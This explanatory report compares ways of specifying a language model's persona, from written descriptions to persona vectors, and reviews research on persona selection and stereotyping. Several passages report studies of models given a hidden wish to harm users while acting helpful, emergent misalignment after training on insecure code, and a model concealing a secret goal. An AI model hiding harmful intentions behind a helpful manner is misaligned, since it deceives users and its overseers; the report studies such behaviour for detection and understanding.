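# Ways of specifying a language model's character: descriptions, example dialogue, soft prompts and persona vectors

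## Characters, specifications and the four media

A large language model continues text by computing how probable each possible continuation is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. The same model can write as a lawyer, a pirate or a bored teenager, so anyone who wants a particular character has to specify it. There are four common ways to do so. The first two are to describe the character in words and to show the model samples of the character's dialogue. The third is to have a computer search for a soft prompt, a string of input numbers that makes the model write as the character. The fourth is to add a persona vector, which is a direction, to the numbers that the model computes between question and answer. Retraining the model is a fifth way, and researchers often compare the other four against it.

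### From predicting text to producing speakers

The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and for any text so far it returns a probability for each of them as the next. To write, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response *r* with *m* tokens is therefore a product:

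P(r | context) = P(r₁ | context) × P(r₂ | context, r₁) × … × P(rₘ | context, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first phase of training, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in books, web pages, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which is poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, goes on to mention the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, and ends with calendar facts and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

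Why should this sort of training produce speakers? Because what comes next in a text depends on who is talking. The thought experiment in *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* is a model trained to predict three people, Larry, Bob and Alice, of whom Larry is rude and impulsive. A model that gave all three the same average style would predict each of them badly. It does better if it picks up from the context whose turn it is. For an ideal predictor one can write this down as a sum over possible characters *c*:

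P(next | context) = Σ P(c | context) × P(next | c, context)

A few rude lines raise Larry's weight in the sum, so the next words come mostly from his part of it. No real model stores a table of characters and their weights, and nobody knows how closely real models approximate the ideal. But the formula does show why a prompt can work, since the prompt changes the first factor.

Predicting real text well takes more than matching a tone of voice. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a passage completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs some internal representation of what David wants and what Linda does not know.

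### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, built a general account on this observation. They claim originality only for naming the idea and collecting the evidence. They hold that pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and machines in its training text. One of these personas is a character labelled "Assistant", who answers a user. Developers can get the model to play this character before any further training. In 2021 Askell and colleagues did this with a prompt containing fourteen conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully, followed by the user's question.

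In post-training, the next stage, developers adjust the weights on dialogues between a user and the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If training rewards giving answer *y* to question *x*, hypotheses about the Assistant that make *y* likely become more probable and the others less probable, much as in Bayes' rule. The result is still a distribution over Assistants, but a narrower one, and whatever a developer or user writes at run time narrows it further.

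The strongest evidence comes from odd generalisation. Researchers trained models to insert security holes into code, and some of the models then generated text expressing a wish to harm people, a result known as emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. One would expect this if the training had been teaching the model what sort of person the Assistant is, because writing bad code on request is little evidence of malice. Training on archaic bird names led a model to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, with 38 states in the Union. There is also evidence from inside the models. Marks and colleagues mention an internal feature that is active both in stories about characters who conceal their thoughts and when Claude Opus 4.5 withholds an answer it has the information to give.

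Most of this evidence is older than the account that explains it, and the account could also have explained the opposite of some results. If the models retrained on insecure code had stayed harmless, someone could have said that this was because most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. The bird-name result would be harder to reverse in this way. Predictions made in advance therefore deserve more weight, and Amram (2026) tested one in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. If post-training selects a persona that already exists in the base model, the base model should carry traces of how that persona writes, even where no reader can see them.

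Amram gave a small post-trained model, Olmo 3 7B, a hidden instruction to love either owls or trains, and had it produce sequences of numbers. He then used the corresponding base model to compute how probable each sequence was after a short paragraph about an owl-loving assistant and after one about a train-loving assistant. The difference, summed over 30 sequences, distinguished the two sources with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn case of one kind scores above one of the other; guessing gives 0.5.) The post-trained model scored 0.61 when asked directly which assistant had written the numbers. When the text was ordinary advice from a model instructed to secretly want to harm the user, the base model scored 0.94 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48.

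The method also failed on number sequences, where it could not tell a secretly harmful model from a secretly friendly one (0.52), and all the base models were small, at about seven billion parameters. Still, the prediction could have turned out wrong, and the result matters for specification because one paragraph of description shifts a base model's probabilities toward the character described, even on details the paragraph doesn't mention. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) adds weaker support. Simple classifiers recovered emotional content from the internals of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained ones. That fits the account, but it would also fit any view on which post-training leaves most of a model's internal workings unchanged.

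Marks and colleagues say they do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They describe a range of views. At one end, the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is a neutral simulation engine with no aims of its own. One of their experiments is evidence against the purest form of the second view. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails, and let the model continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas the base model, over many variants, gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter statement for lay readers, adds that longer and heavier post-training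 may produce systems that resemble personas less.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* raises a different objection, accepting that the picture is useful but denying that all characters have the same status. The essay discusses an exchange between Lindsey and the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that Claude realises the Assistant and does not merely play it. Lindsey asks what, in that case, the model does when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. The essay answers that the Assistant fits the model's actual situation and Kennedy does not. A simulated Kennedy cannot sign a cheque or telephone his wife, and he inexplicably knows every common programming language. The Assistant expects users, files and code interpreters, and it finds them. Training that exposes a model to the results of its own actions should therefore push it towards an accurate picture of itself, whatever the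 developers write.

Nobody appears to have tested this argument by giving a model Kennedy's character and training it on coding tasks to see whether the character lasts. The argument also concerns what a model settles into under long training, whereas a prompt can get ten good lines of Kennedy out of one. But it gives a reason to expect that some traits can be chosen freely, such as a name, a tone or a sense of humour, while others meet resistance. For example, a character that has hands should be harder to specify than one that has opinions.

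### Definitions, and a nurse

To compare ways of specifying a character, we can define a character as a function from situations to probability distributions over responses. The situation *s* is everything up to the moment of reply, including what the other person just said, what came before, and where the conversation takes place. The function gives a distribution rather than a single reply because a person asked the same question twice will rarely answer in the same words.

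Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a persona more narrowly, as a stable, recognisable profile of dispositions that can be interpreted as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Many roles that a model plays may not qualify. The broader definition suits this report better, since a specification can accidentally produce a set of habits that don't form a coherent character.

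A specification *z* is any input or intervention that changes which function the model realises. With weights θ, the character that results is

c_z(s) = P_θ( · | s, z)

When *z* is empty, the result is the default character, which in most chat products is the Assistant. The medium is what *z* consists of, which can be words, dialogue, learned input vectors or a direction in the model's internal space. The formula contains θ as well as *z*, so the same specification selects a different function when given to a different model. *z* is usually short, but a character covers every situation, so several characters will fit the same *z*. This is called underdetermination.

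*Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) shows that descriptions change the function, and by different amounts in different models. A classifier had to identify which of 43 assigned personas had written each of 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. Among texts by a single model, Gemma's personas were the easiest to recognise (50.8%) and Qwen's the hardest.

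Maureen is an invented character who can serve as an example in all four media. She is a retired ward nurse who is blunt and kind. She is a fair test because she has to be both in the same sentence, and the two traits tend to appear separately in text. When Lambert illustrates style with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, the blunt one ("stop overthinking it") is also the cold one, and the warm one is gentle throughout.

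### One request through the model

Suppose a man writes to her: "I cut my hand on Thursday and it's gone red and hot. Can it wait till Monday?"

The software first joins the text into one string, in this order: the system message (text that a developer places before the conversation), any sample dialogues, the man's question, and a marker that opens the reply. It then splits the string into tokens. Written descriptions and exemplars (samples of the character's dialogue or writing) both enter here as ordinary text and are processed in the same way as the question.

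Next, the model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary item. In a model of width 4,096, each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers. A soft prompt is a short run of vectors of the same width, which the software inserts into the sequence of looked-up vectors. Training sets these vectors directly, so they need not match any row of the table.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Large models have dozens of layers. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds something to the vector at every position. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token.

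Attention lets the phrase "retired ward nurse" affect a reply perhaps two hundred tokens later. Every position stores a key, which indexes its content, and a value, which is the content. Each later position forms a query, compares it with the keys, and takes in the values in proportion to how well their keys match. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

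A persona vector is applied in the middle of this stack. It is a direction in the space of activations, usually the difference between the model's average activation when it shows a trait and when it does not. In Lambert's account of activation steering, the software replaces the activation *h* at a chosen layer with *h* + α*v* at each token of the reply, where *v* is the persona vector and α is the steering coefficient. According to Beckmann and Butlin, steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has essentially no effect in late ones, presumably because earlier layers have already determined what kind of answer the model will give.

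After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. When the specified character is Maureen, "No" should be a likely first word. The program draws a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

All four media change the model's activations and leave its weights alone. With descriptions and example dialogue, the model computes the change from text that a person can read. With a persona vector, the experimenter sets the change directly, without text. The model processes a soft prompt the same way as text, but an optimiser chooses the prompt's content.

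| Medium | Where it enters | Maureen's specification |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | As tokens | "You are Maureen, 71, a retired ward nurse. You tell people the truth in short sentences, because you care what happens to them. You never flatter and you don't lecture." |
| Example dialogue | As tokens | A woman asks whether she can drive home after sedation. Maureen replies: "No. Ring your sister. She'd sooner fetch you now than visit you on a ward." Four or five more exchanges like it follow. |
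| Soft prompt | After the embedding lookup | Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each, beginning 0.013, −0.872, 0.240 … |
| Persona vectors | At a middle layer, for each token of the reply | activation + 1.5 × (blunt direction) + 1.0 × (kind direction) |

The digits and coefficients are arbitrary, but the format of each entry is realistic. The description gives her age and career but leaves the model to fill in how she talks, while the dialogue shows how she talks but leaves out her age and career. The soft prompt may contain all of this or none of it, and we can't tell which by looking at it. The two directions set the strength of two traits and give no biography. A third direction could help with that, since Beckmann and Butlin describe work in which Lu and colleagues recorded an average activation for each of 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost".

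### Precision, stability and auditability

Precision is how closely the character produced matches the one intended. If *c\** is the intended function, precision is high when the distance between *c\**(s) and *c_z*(s), averaged over the situations that matter, is small. The average has to include situations unrelated to the specified traits. If Maureen is as blunt as intended but has also become careless about doses or newly conservative about politics, precision is low. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) takes its title from this distinction between showing a trait and changing nothing else. Nobody can write *c\** down in full, so researchers use stand-ins such as questionnaires, judges' ratings or classifiers. The 32.6% above is a rather loose stand-in, because it shows that the personas differed from one another, and a persona can be easy to recognise and still be a caricature.

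Stability is how far the character stays the same over turns, wordings, contexts and model versions. A Maureen who turns into a chirpy assistant after forty messages is unstable because the intended character would not change in this way. The real Maureen would give the same advice about an infected hand at the start of a conversation as after forty messages about roses. This counts as instability even though, if the situation includes the whole conversation so far, the changing Maureen is technically still one function. Tests of stability therefore compare the model's behaviour across pairs of situations that ought to make no difference to her. Anthropic's page on the *assistant axis* describes a way to detect such a change in the model's activations. Researchers found a direction in activation space that goes with Assistant-like behaviour, and a model's position along it shows when the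 model begins to drift towards another character.

Auditability is how well someone can tell from a specification which character it selects. A specification can be easy to read and still be hard to audit. The hidden prompt in Amram's experiment, written in plain English, gives the model a secret desire to harm the user, then tells it to act helpful, harmless and honest. On questions that offered an opening for harm, a judge found the model's answers harmful no more often than those of a model without the prompt, though someone reading the prompt might well have expected some harm.

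Each of these properties can occur without the other two. A soft prompt trained on hundreds of Maureen's replies to opening questions might have only precision. It might reproduce her almost perfectly in a first answer but lose her by the tenth turn, for which it had no training, and someone inspecting it would see only 81,920 numbers. A strong push along an unlabelled direction that happens to produce curtness could have only stability. Because the software adds it afresh at each token, it could keep a model curt on every topic and at every turn, at least until the next model version, but the character would not be Maureen, and the bare vector gives no hint of what it does. The two-word instruction "Be blunt" has only the third property. Anyone with some experience of chat models can foresee that it will produce the usual assistant in shorter sentences, with no sign of a nurse's background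 and not much kindness, and that the assistant will slide back to its old manner as the conversation goes on.

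## What it means for a specification to leave a character open

The instruction "Be blunt" fits Maureen, a drill sergeant and a surgeon at the end of a double shift equally well. Any of them would tell the man with the infected hand not to wait till Monday, but their replies would differ if he then said he was frightened of hospitals.

To make this exact, let F(*z*) be the set of characters that fit the specification *z*. A character fits a description if everything in the description is true of it, and it fits a set of exemplars if it could easily have produced them. A soft prompt or a persona vector makes no claims that could be true or false. For these, fitting has to mean agreement with whatever their maker had to go on, such as the dialogues that trained the soft prompt or the trait that gave the vector its label. The specification leaves the character open in situation *s* when

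there are *c* and *c′* in F(*z*) with *c*(*s*) ≠ *c′*(*s*)

and it underdetermines the character when there is at least one such situation. Since every short specification does this, what matters is where the fitting characters differ, and by how much.

When the specification *z* leaves a question about the character open, the model still answers it, because its training determines the answer. A firm answer from one model therefore doesn't show that the specification determined it.

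### Chance, vagueness and ignorance

Variation between replies is not openness, since one and the same Maureen can say "No" once and "Not a chance" the next time.

Vague wording is also different from leaving a character open. "Always answer in exactly eleven words" is precise but leaves almost everything about the speaker open. "Be fairly blunt" is vague, because nobody can say where "fairly blunt" stops, but it can still settle what a character does, since every fairly blunt nurse would send the man to a doctor.

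Not knowing a fact about a character is different from the specification leaving that fact open. Suppose a developer writes in a hidden system message that Maureen once gave a patient the wrong drug. A user could talk to her for an hour without learning this, but someone who inspected the system more closely could find out. Rereading her description won't reveal how many children she has, because the specification doesn't settle it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "public underdetermination" to mean that the visible conversation doesn't single out one secret, which can be true even when the system has the secret written down.

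### The coin-tosser and the mixture

When the running model still leaves the character open, it is harder to tell this openness from a single character's random behavior. Suppose a model answers each of two questions honestly half the time. It may be playing one character who chooses at random, before each answer, whether to be honest. Or it may select either an honest character or a liar at random at the start of each conversation and play that character throughout.

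| First answer, second answer | One character tossing coins | Honest character or liar, drawn once |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, honest | 25% | 50% |
| Honest, dishonest | 25% | 0% |
| Dishonest, honest | 25% | 0% |
| Dishonest, dishonest | 25% | 50% |
| The two agree | 50% | 100% |

Someone who looks at one answer per conversation will find that 50% of the answers are honest in both cases, however many conversations they collect. Comparing pairs of answers from the same conversation distinguishes the two cases.

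Real models will often fall in between. If each conversation draws a character who answers honestly with probability *p*, independently each time, and *p* averages one half, the two answers agree with probability ½ + 2 Var(*p*). For example, if half the characters are honest 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the answers agree 68% of the time. The rate of agreement therefore measures how much the characters differ in honesty.

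The model doesn't need to store the result of the draw separately, because the first answer is part of the context when it computes the second. After an honest first answer, an ideal predictor gives the liar zero weight. Before that answer exists, the character could still turn out to be either honest or a liar.

Behaviour that seems to come from one character may also come from two. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might always play Alice, who knows about the Games and lies, or it might switch from Alice to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, when the Games come up. Both characters would give the same denial to a question about the Games alone, but a message that also asks about a 2023 event should show which one is answering, because only Alice can answer that part.

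### Twenty questions

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a language model leaves its whole character open in roughly the way the mixture leaves honesty open. They illustrate this with the game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes/no questions. A model asked to think of an object will say that it has done so, but on their account it hasn't chosen one. It generates each answer to be consistent with the earlier ones, and each answer rules out some of the objects that were still possible.

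Suppose someone playing twenty questions with a model gives up and asks what the object was, and the model names a hedgehog. The player regenerates the reply, and the model now names a tortoise, which also fits all the earlier answers. Someone who had really been thinking of a hedgehog couldn't do that. Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as existing in superposition, and they think the same is true of the possible characters: the model keeps a distribution over them, which the conversation narrows, and never commits to one. They were writing about base models and gave no data.

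The regeneration test has a weakness at temperature 0, the setting at which the program always takes the most probable token. Regeneration should then produce the same hedgehog every time, even if there was no hedgehog until the player asked. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, avoided this problem by asking earlier and more often. A model secretly picked one of ten numbers or objects and answered another model's questions. After each turn, the experimenters copied the conversation and asked, in the copy only, which item the model had picked. GPT-4o, at temperature 0, changed its item on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and at least once in every game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its number on every turn but its object on only 12%. Random sampling of the model's replies can't explain these changes, which occurred as the conversation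 changed.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model has one number in mind and answers truthfully, its probabilities of saying "yes" must add up to 1. For eleven of the models the total was below 0.05, so they denied nearly every guess. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 when choosing from ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.005 with forty. A total far from 1 shows that the model either had no number in mind or misreported it, but not which, and a model with no number in mind could still have a total near 1.

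Contradictions are weaker evidence of whether the model has chosen an object. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a version of twenty questions that the model loses as soon as one answer conflicts with another. Huang and colleagues ran a similar game with up to 250 questions about size, weight and hardness. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, and in only 27.5% when the experimenters named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. Most of the failures must therefore have a cause other than the lack of a chosen object. A model could also pass without choosing an object by carefully checking its earlier answers.

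Baldelli and colleagues ran the cleanest test, in which they split conversations into branches. After four turns of Hangman, they asked the model in one branch to reveal its word. In other branches, they asked about five candidate words that all fitted the board, including the revealed word. The model passed if it confirmed the revealed word and denied the other four. Four open-weight models passed in 2% to 12% of games. They passed in 76% to 100% when a fixed routine made them rewrite a private note every turn. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested a remedy of this kind in a footnote, a hidden monologue that records the object.

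Baldelli and colleagues also give a proof that a model without private memory must fail. Suppose two words fit the board, and the player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them. The correct reply depends on the word, but a model that sees only the conversation has the same probability of giving each reply whichever word is supposed to be the secret, so it can't be right in both cases. The argument assumes that the secret could have been different while the conversation stayed the same. It wouldn't apply to a model that always chose "jazz", because the opening line would determine the word even though the player couldn't work it out. The GPT-4o version that Huang and colleagues tested came close to this. At a temperature of 0.1, it answered "yes" to seven in about 90% of trials and almost never to anything but six or seven.

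The experiments support the claim about objects for chat models of 2024 and 2025 without private notes. Extending it to characters needs more caution, because nearly every line Maureen speaks is evidence of how blunt she is, whereas nothing in a conversation favours a hedgehog over a tortoise until a question separates them. Post-training has also narrowed the range of characters that a chat model plays by default. The comparison works best for Maureen's biography. Asked whether she has children, she might say she has two sons in one conversation and none in the next, and each answer would hold as long as it stayed in the context.

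### What would Maureen do?

Maureen's description doesn't settle whether she would report a former colleague who took morphine home for a dying husband. Nothing in the training text settles it either, since she is invented. Philosophers have met the same problem in novels. In "Truth in Fiction" (1978), David Lewis proposed that something is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds most like ours where someone tells the story as known fact. On this account, Sherlock Holmes has two kidneys even if Conan Doyle never mentions them, because people in worlds like ours generally do. A second version in the paper replaces the facts of our world with the common beliefs of the author's community.

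The method fills many gaps and leaves others open. Futility Closet's *A Glass Darkly* (2020) repeats the philosopher Terence Parsons's question of whether Holmes has a mole on his back. He has one in some of the closest worlds and not in others, so neither answer is true in the stories. The question about the morphine looks much the same. In some worlds that fit Maureen's description she telephones the hospital, and in others she shuts the kitchen door and talks her friend into stopping. On Elliott's reading of Lewis in *Fictional Truth, Fictional Names*, a fictional name picks out in each world whoever fits the story there, so there is no single real Maureen whose decision remains undiscovered.

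Lewis also thought that other stories can fill the gaps in a story. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), he says that a dragon called Scrulch can breathe fire in his own tale because dragons do so in other tales. Models do something similar. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of AI systems in takeover stories. Lewis even thought that Holmes could arguably have solved one of Hercule Poirot's cases sooner than Poirot did. So on his view, a question about a character in a situation that no author wrote can sometimes have an answer.

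The analogy fails because Conan Doyle's books can leave the question of the mole unanswered for ever, but a model playing Holmes has to produce some reply when a user asks. Deflecting is also a reply, and some characters who fit the specification would deflect while others would answer. The reply then becomes part of the text that the model continues. Asking the model is therefore more like asking Conan Doyle to write another page than looking something up in a finished book, except that the user can also regenerate the reply.

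A model may have Maureen report her colleague in 100 runs out of 100 even though her description leaves the choice open. Similarly, GPT-4o tends to pick seven when told to think of a number, though the instruction doesn't specify seven. "Maureen would report her" can mean that every character who fits the description would do so, and in that sense it is neither true nor false here, like the claim about the mole. It can also mean that a particular model, given this description, usually produces that answer. That is either true or false, but it is partly a fact about the model and may change with the next version.

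Lewis's treatment of inconsistent stories helps when a character's details differ between conversations. Watson's wound is in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another. Lewis divides such a story into consistent fragments. He first counted as true only what holds in every fragment, but came to prefer counting whatever holds in at least one, without combining the fragments. On the later view, it is true that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that it is in both. If each conversation is treated as a fragment, the stable part of Maureen as one model plays her is what holds in all of them, which excludes her two sons because they belong to only one.

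A specification can leave open who is speaking. "You are Maureen" could describe a retired nurse or the Assistant playing one. Both would give the same replies until a user asked, "Are you really a nurse? I'll do whatever you tell me." Lewis describes a similar puzzle about a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who tells boastful lies. He couldn't say what distinguishes pretending to be a man who pretends from pretending to be a man who tells the truth. For a model, the two readings at least lead to different behaviour when a user asks that question, and a developer can add a sentence about it to the specification.

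### When openness does harm

Most of what a specification leaves open is harmless. Nobody needs to know about Maureen's moles, and no description could settle every detail. Precision also depends only on the situations that matter. If every character that fits the specification would behave acceptably in a situation, the developer can leave that behavior to the model.

But people can care that something is settled without caring how. Baldelli and colleagues ran their branching test on models playing a patient for a medical student who is practising diagnosis. The student doesn't mind whether the patient has pneumonia or bronchitis, but the patient must have one of them, because the student is learning to narrow down the possibilities. If the illness isn't fixed, each test may teach the student nothing. The four models without private notes passed in 2% to 26% of conversations. With notes,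 one reached 96%, but another only 18%. Since the models play the role confidently and each answer sounds reasonable, a student may never notice that the patient has no fixed illness.

Trivial details can also affect serious ones. If a user asks Maureen whether she smokes and the model has her answer defiantly that she smokes forty a day, that reply becomes evidence about what kind of person she is, and her later advice about a cough may be worse as a result. A developer who didn't specify whether she smokes, because it seemed unimportant, has then left that advice open too.

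A user who can keep starting new conversations is likely to meet even a rare character eventually. Suppose one conversation in twenty draws a careless Maureen, who thinks an infected hand can wait. A man who hopes to hear this and starts twenty conversations has a 64% chance of meeting her at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Asking her whether she is sure won't help him, because she stays careless for the whole conversation. If Maureen instead tossed a coin before each answer, she might contradict herself when he asked again, which would show him that her advice was unreliable.

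## Descriptions in words

If Maureen thinks an infected hand can wait in one sample out of twenty, her developer will probably add "You never let an infection wait" to the description. The effect of this sentence depends on how the model uses a description, and chat models use descriptions in two ways at once.

### Evidence and orders

To a base model, a description is evidence about the speaker, as Larry's rude lines were. An ideal predictor would weigh each character *c* in the light of the description *z* by Bayes' rule:

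P(c | z) ∝ P(z | c) × P(c)

P(c) is how common such characters are in the training text, and P(z | c) is how likely a writer is to describe such a character in these words. Whatever the description doesn't mention comes from P(c). The description's wording matters as well as its facts, because writers choose different words for different people.

Instruction training leads a model to also treat a description as an order. The model has seen many examples in which the system message gives an order and the good reply obeys it, so it tries to comply with "You are a retired ward nurse", and the easiest way to comply is to bring up the ward. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a dissertation on imitating human users, gives an example. The speaker has a private list of preferences for a day out, including outdoor seating because of Covid, and an assistant opens by asking how they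 are. The human participant and a base model both said they were fine. An instruction-tuned model said this too, but added that it was in town for the day and wanted Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, instruction-tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per utterance, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

So a chat model told that Maureen is blunt will both infer what sort of woman people call blunt and make her bluntness conspicuous. A real nurse, by contrast, can talk about roses without mentioning her career or her manner.

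### What different descriptions rule out

| Kind of description | Maureen's version | Whom it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait list | "Blunt, kind, hard to shock" | People who flatter or fuss | Her past, her knowledge, and which trait wins when two conflict |
| Role | "A retired ward nurse" | People who have never worked on a ward | Her temperament and private opinions |
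| Demographic facts | "Female, 71, English, lives alone" | People of another age, sex or country | Nearly everything she might say |
| Life narrative | Three pages on her training, her marriage and her last night shift | People who would have lived it or told it differently | Situations unlike any in the story |

Demographic facts tell a model the least about how a character thinks or acts, although they look the most exact. For example, two 71-year-old women can hold opposite opinions about antibiotics. Trait words apply to almost every situation, but they don't specify very precisely what the character would do.

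The name of a famous character is a special case of a role, and it specifies a lot in very few words. On Character.ai, a site for role-play chatbots, users fill in a short character sheet. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive finds some of the results pretty good even though the underlying models are weak. He explains that the models have already learned about characters like Batman in detail, mainly from fan fiction, so the sheet only has to supplement that. A sheet for Maureen would need more detail because there is no fan fiction about her.

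A life narrative specifies a character by accumulating details. In one that Kang prints, the narrator is in their sixties, grew up hungry in the backwoods, and remembers their mother spending the grocery money on roses because they were only 29 cents a stem. The child would have preferred bread and milk but didn't dare say so. The passage about the roses contains no trait words, but most people wouldn't fit it.

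### Wine and cheese

Guive also tried to make a model play the main character of a story he was writing. He gave it a 300-word description that mentioned she was half French, and in reply to his first message she started talking about wine and cheese, unprompted. When he put the full text of the story into the prompt instead, she responded convincingly even in situations far from the plot. He thinks 300 words are too few, so the model falls back on a crude stereotype. This is an anecdote about one character, and Guive was the only judge.

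That leaves something unexplained. Why should the model fall back on a stereotype, when it could fall back on an ordinary half-French woman, who gets through most conversations without mentioning cheese? Bayes' rule suggests an answer, because writers don't mention ancestry at random. Suppose one half-French woman in ten talks to strangers about wine, and writers mention the ancestry of such women five times as often as that of the others. Then among women whom a text describes as half French, the share who talk about wine is

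(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 36%

The numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't depend on them. A model that learns from descriptions will exaggerate the traits that descriptions tend to mention, and an instruction-tuned model will also make it obvious that it is responding to the word "French".

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled comparison of nine ways to give a model the same demographic facts, based on the prompts in 47 earlier papers. The role could be assigned as a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through an interview in which the persona has already answered questions about race and gender. The facts could appear in an ordinary phrase, as labelled categories, or only through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". Five open models wrote self-descriptions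 and social media bios for 15 groups, one for each combination of five racial or ethnic categories and three genders.

To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted marked words, which occur significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white or male personas. These included "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for Asian personas, "beer" and "computer" for white men, and "yoga" for white women. Although every prompt was in English, Hispanic personas wrote in another language in up to 10.5% of responses, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group.

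The format made a large difference to how unevenly the marked words fell across the groups. Lutz and colleagues measured this unevenness as the standard deviation of the count and ran a regression on it for each model. For Llama 3.3 70B writing self-descriptions from the direct instruction with an ordinary phrase, the regression predicts a standard deviation of about 14.3 words. Using a surname lowers this by 5.9 and using the interview lowers it by 5.3, so using both would leave 3.1 if their effects add. Across the five models, surnames lowered the standard deviation by between 3.2 and 11.4 words and interviews by between 2.6 and 10.0. The third-person format made almost no difference.

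The invented wine example suggests one explanation, which the study didn't test. An interviewer asks everyone the same question, so a speaker who answers with their ethnicity isn't signaling that it matters to what follows. In the example, the factor of five would drop to one, and the share of people who talk about wine would return to 10%. If this is right, form-style labels should help too, because a form also asks everyone, and they did help significantly in four of the five models.

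The study's survey test partly checks whether the count fell because the models had stopped using the demographic facts. The models answered 100 Pew Research Center opinion questions in persona, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the real groups by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Random answers scored 0.25. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, scored 0.14 when told the facts directly and 0.12 when it got them by interview, so it was still using them in the interview, and slightly better. With surnames it scored 0.14 in every format, so in that case the count may have fallen because the models stopped using the demographic information. Surnames can also suggest the wrong group. One model turned a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose name is common among Black Americans, into a history enthusiast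 from Paris.

Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did worse than random answers on the survey. Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single option in 88% of cases. One woman with strong opinions might answer that way, but the distribution is far too narrow to represent a group.

### Life stories and missing fields

If short descriptions lead to stereotypes, longer ones should do better. Kang tested this with long descriptions he calls backstories. A base model responded to "Tell me about yourself" about ten thousand times, describing a different life each time. The researchers then asked each narrator for details such as age, education and income, matched the narrators to real respondents in Pew surveys, added each respondent's demographic facts to the matching story, and asked the model the survey questions. For comparison, they gave the same model only the demographic facts, as a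 short biography or a list of questions and answers. The figures below are Wasserstein distances for the base model Llama 3 70B, and the last column gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample.

| Survey topic | Better of the two short profiles | Life story | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine | 0.238 | 0.227 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.081 |

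The life stories did best each time, but they closed only 4% to 14% of the gap between the short profile and the human halves. With a second model, Mixtral 8x22B, they did best on food and medicine but worse than the short biography on the other two topics.

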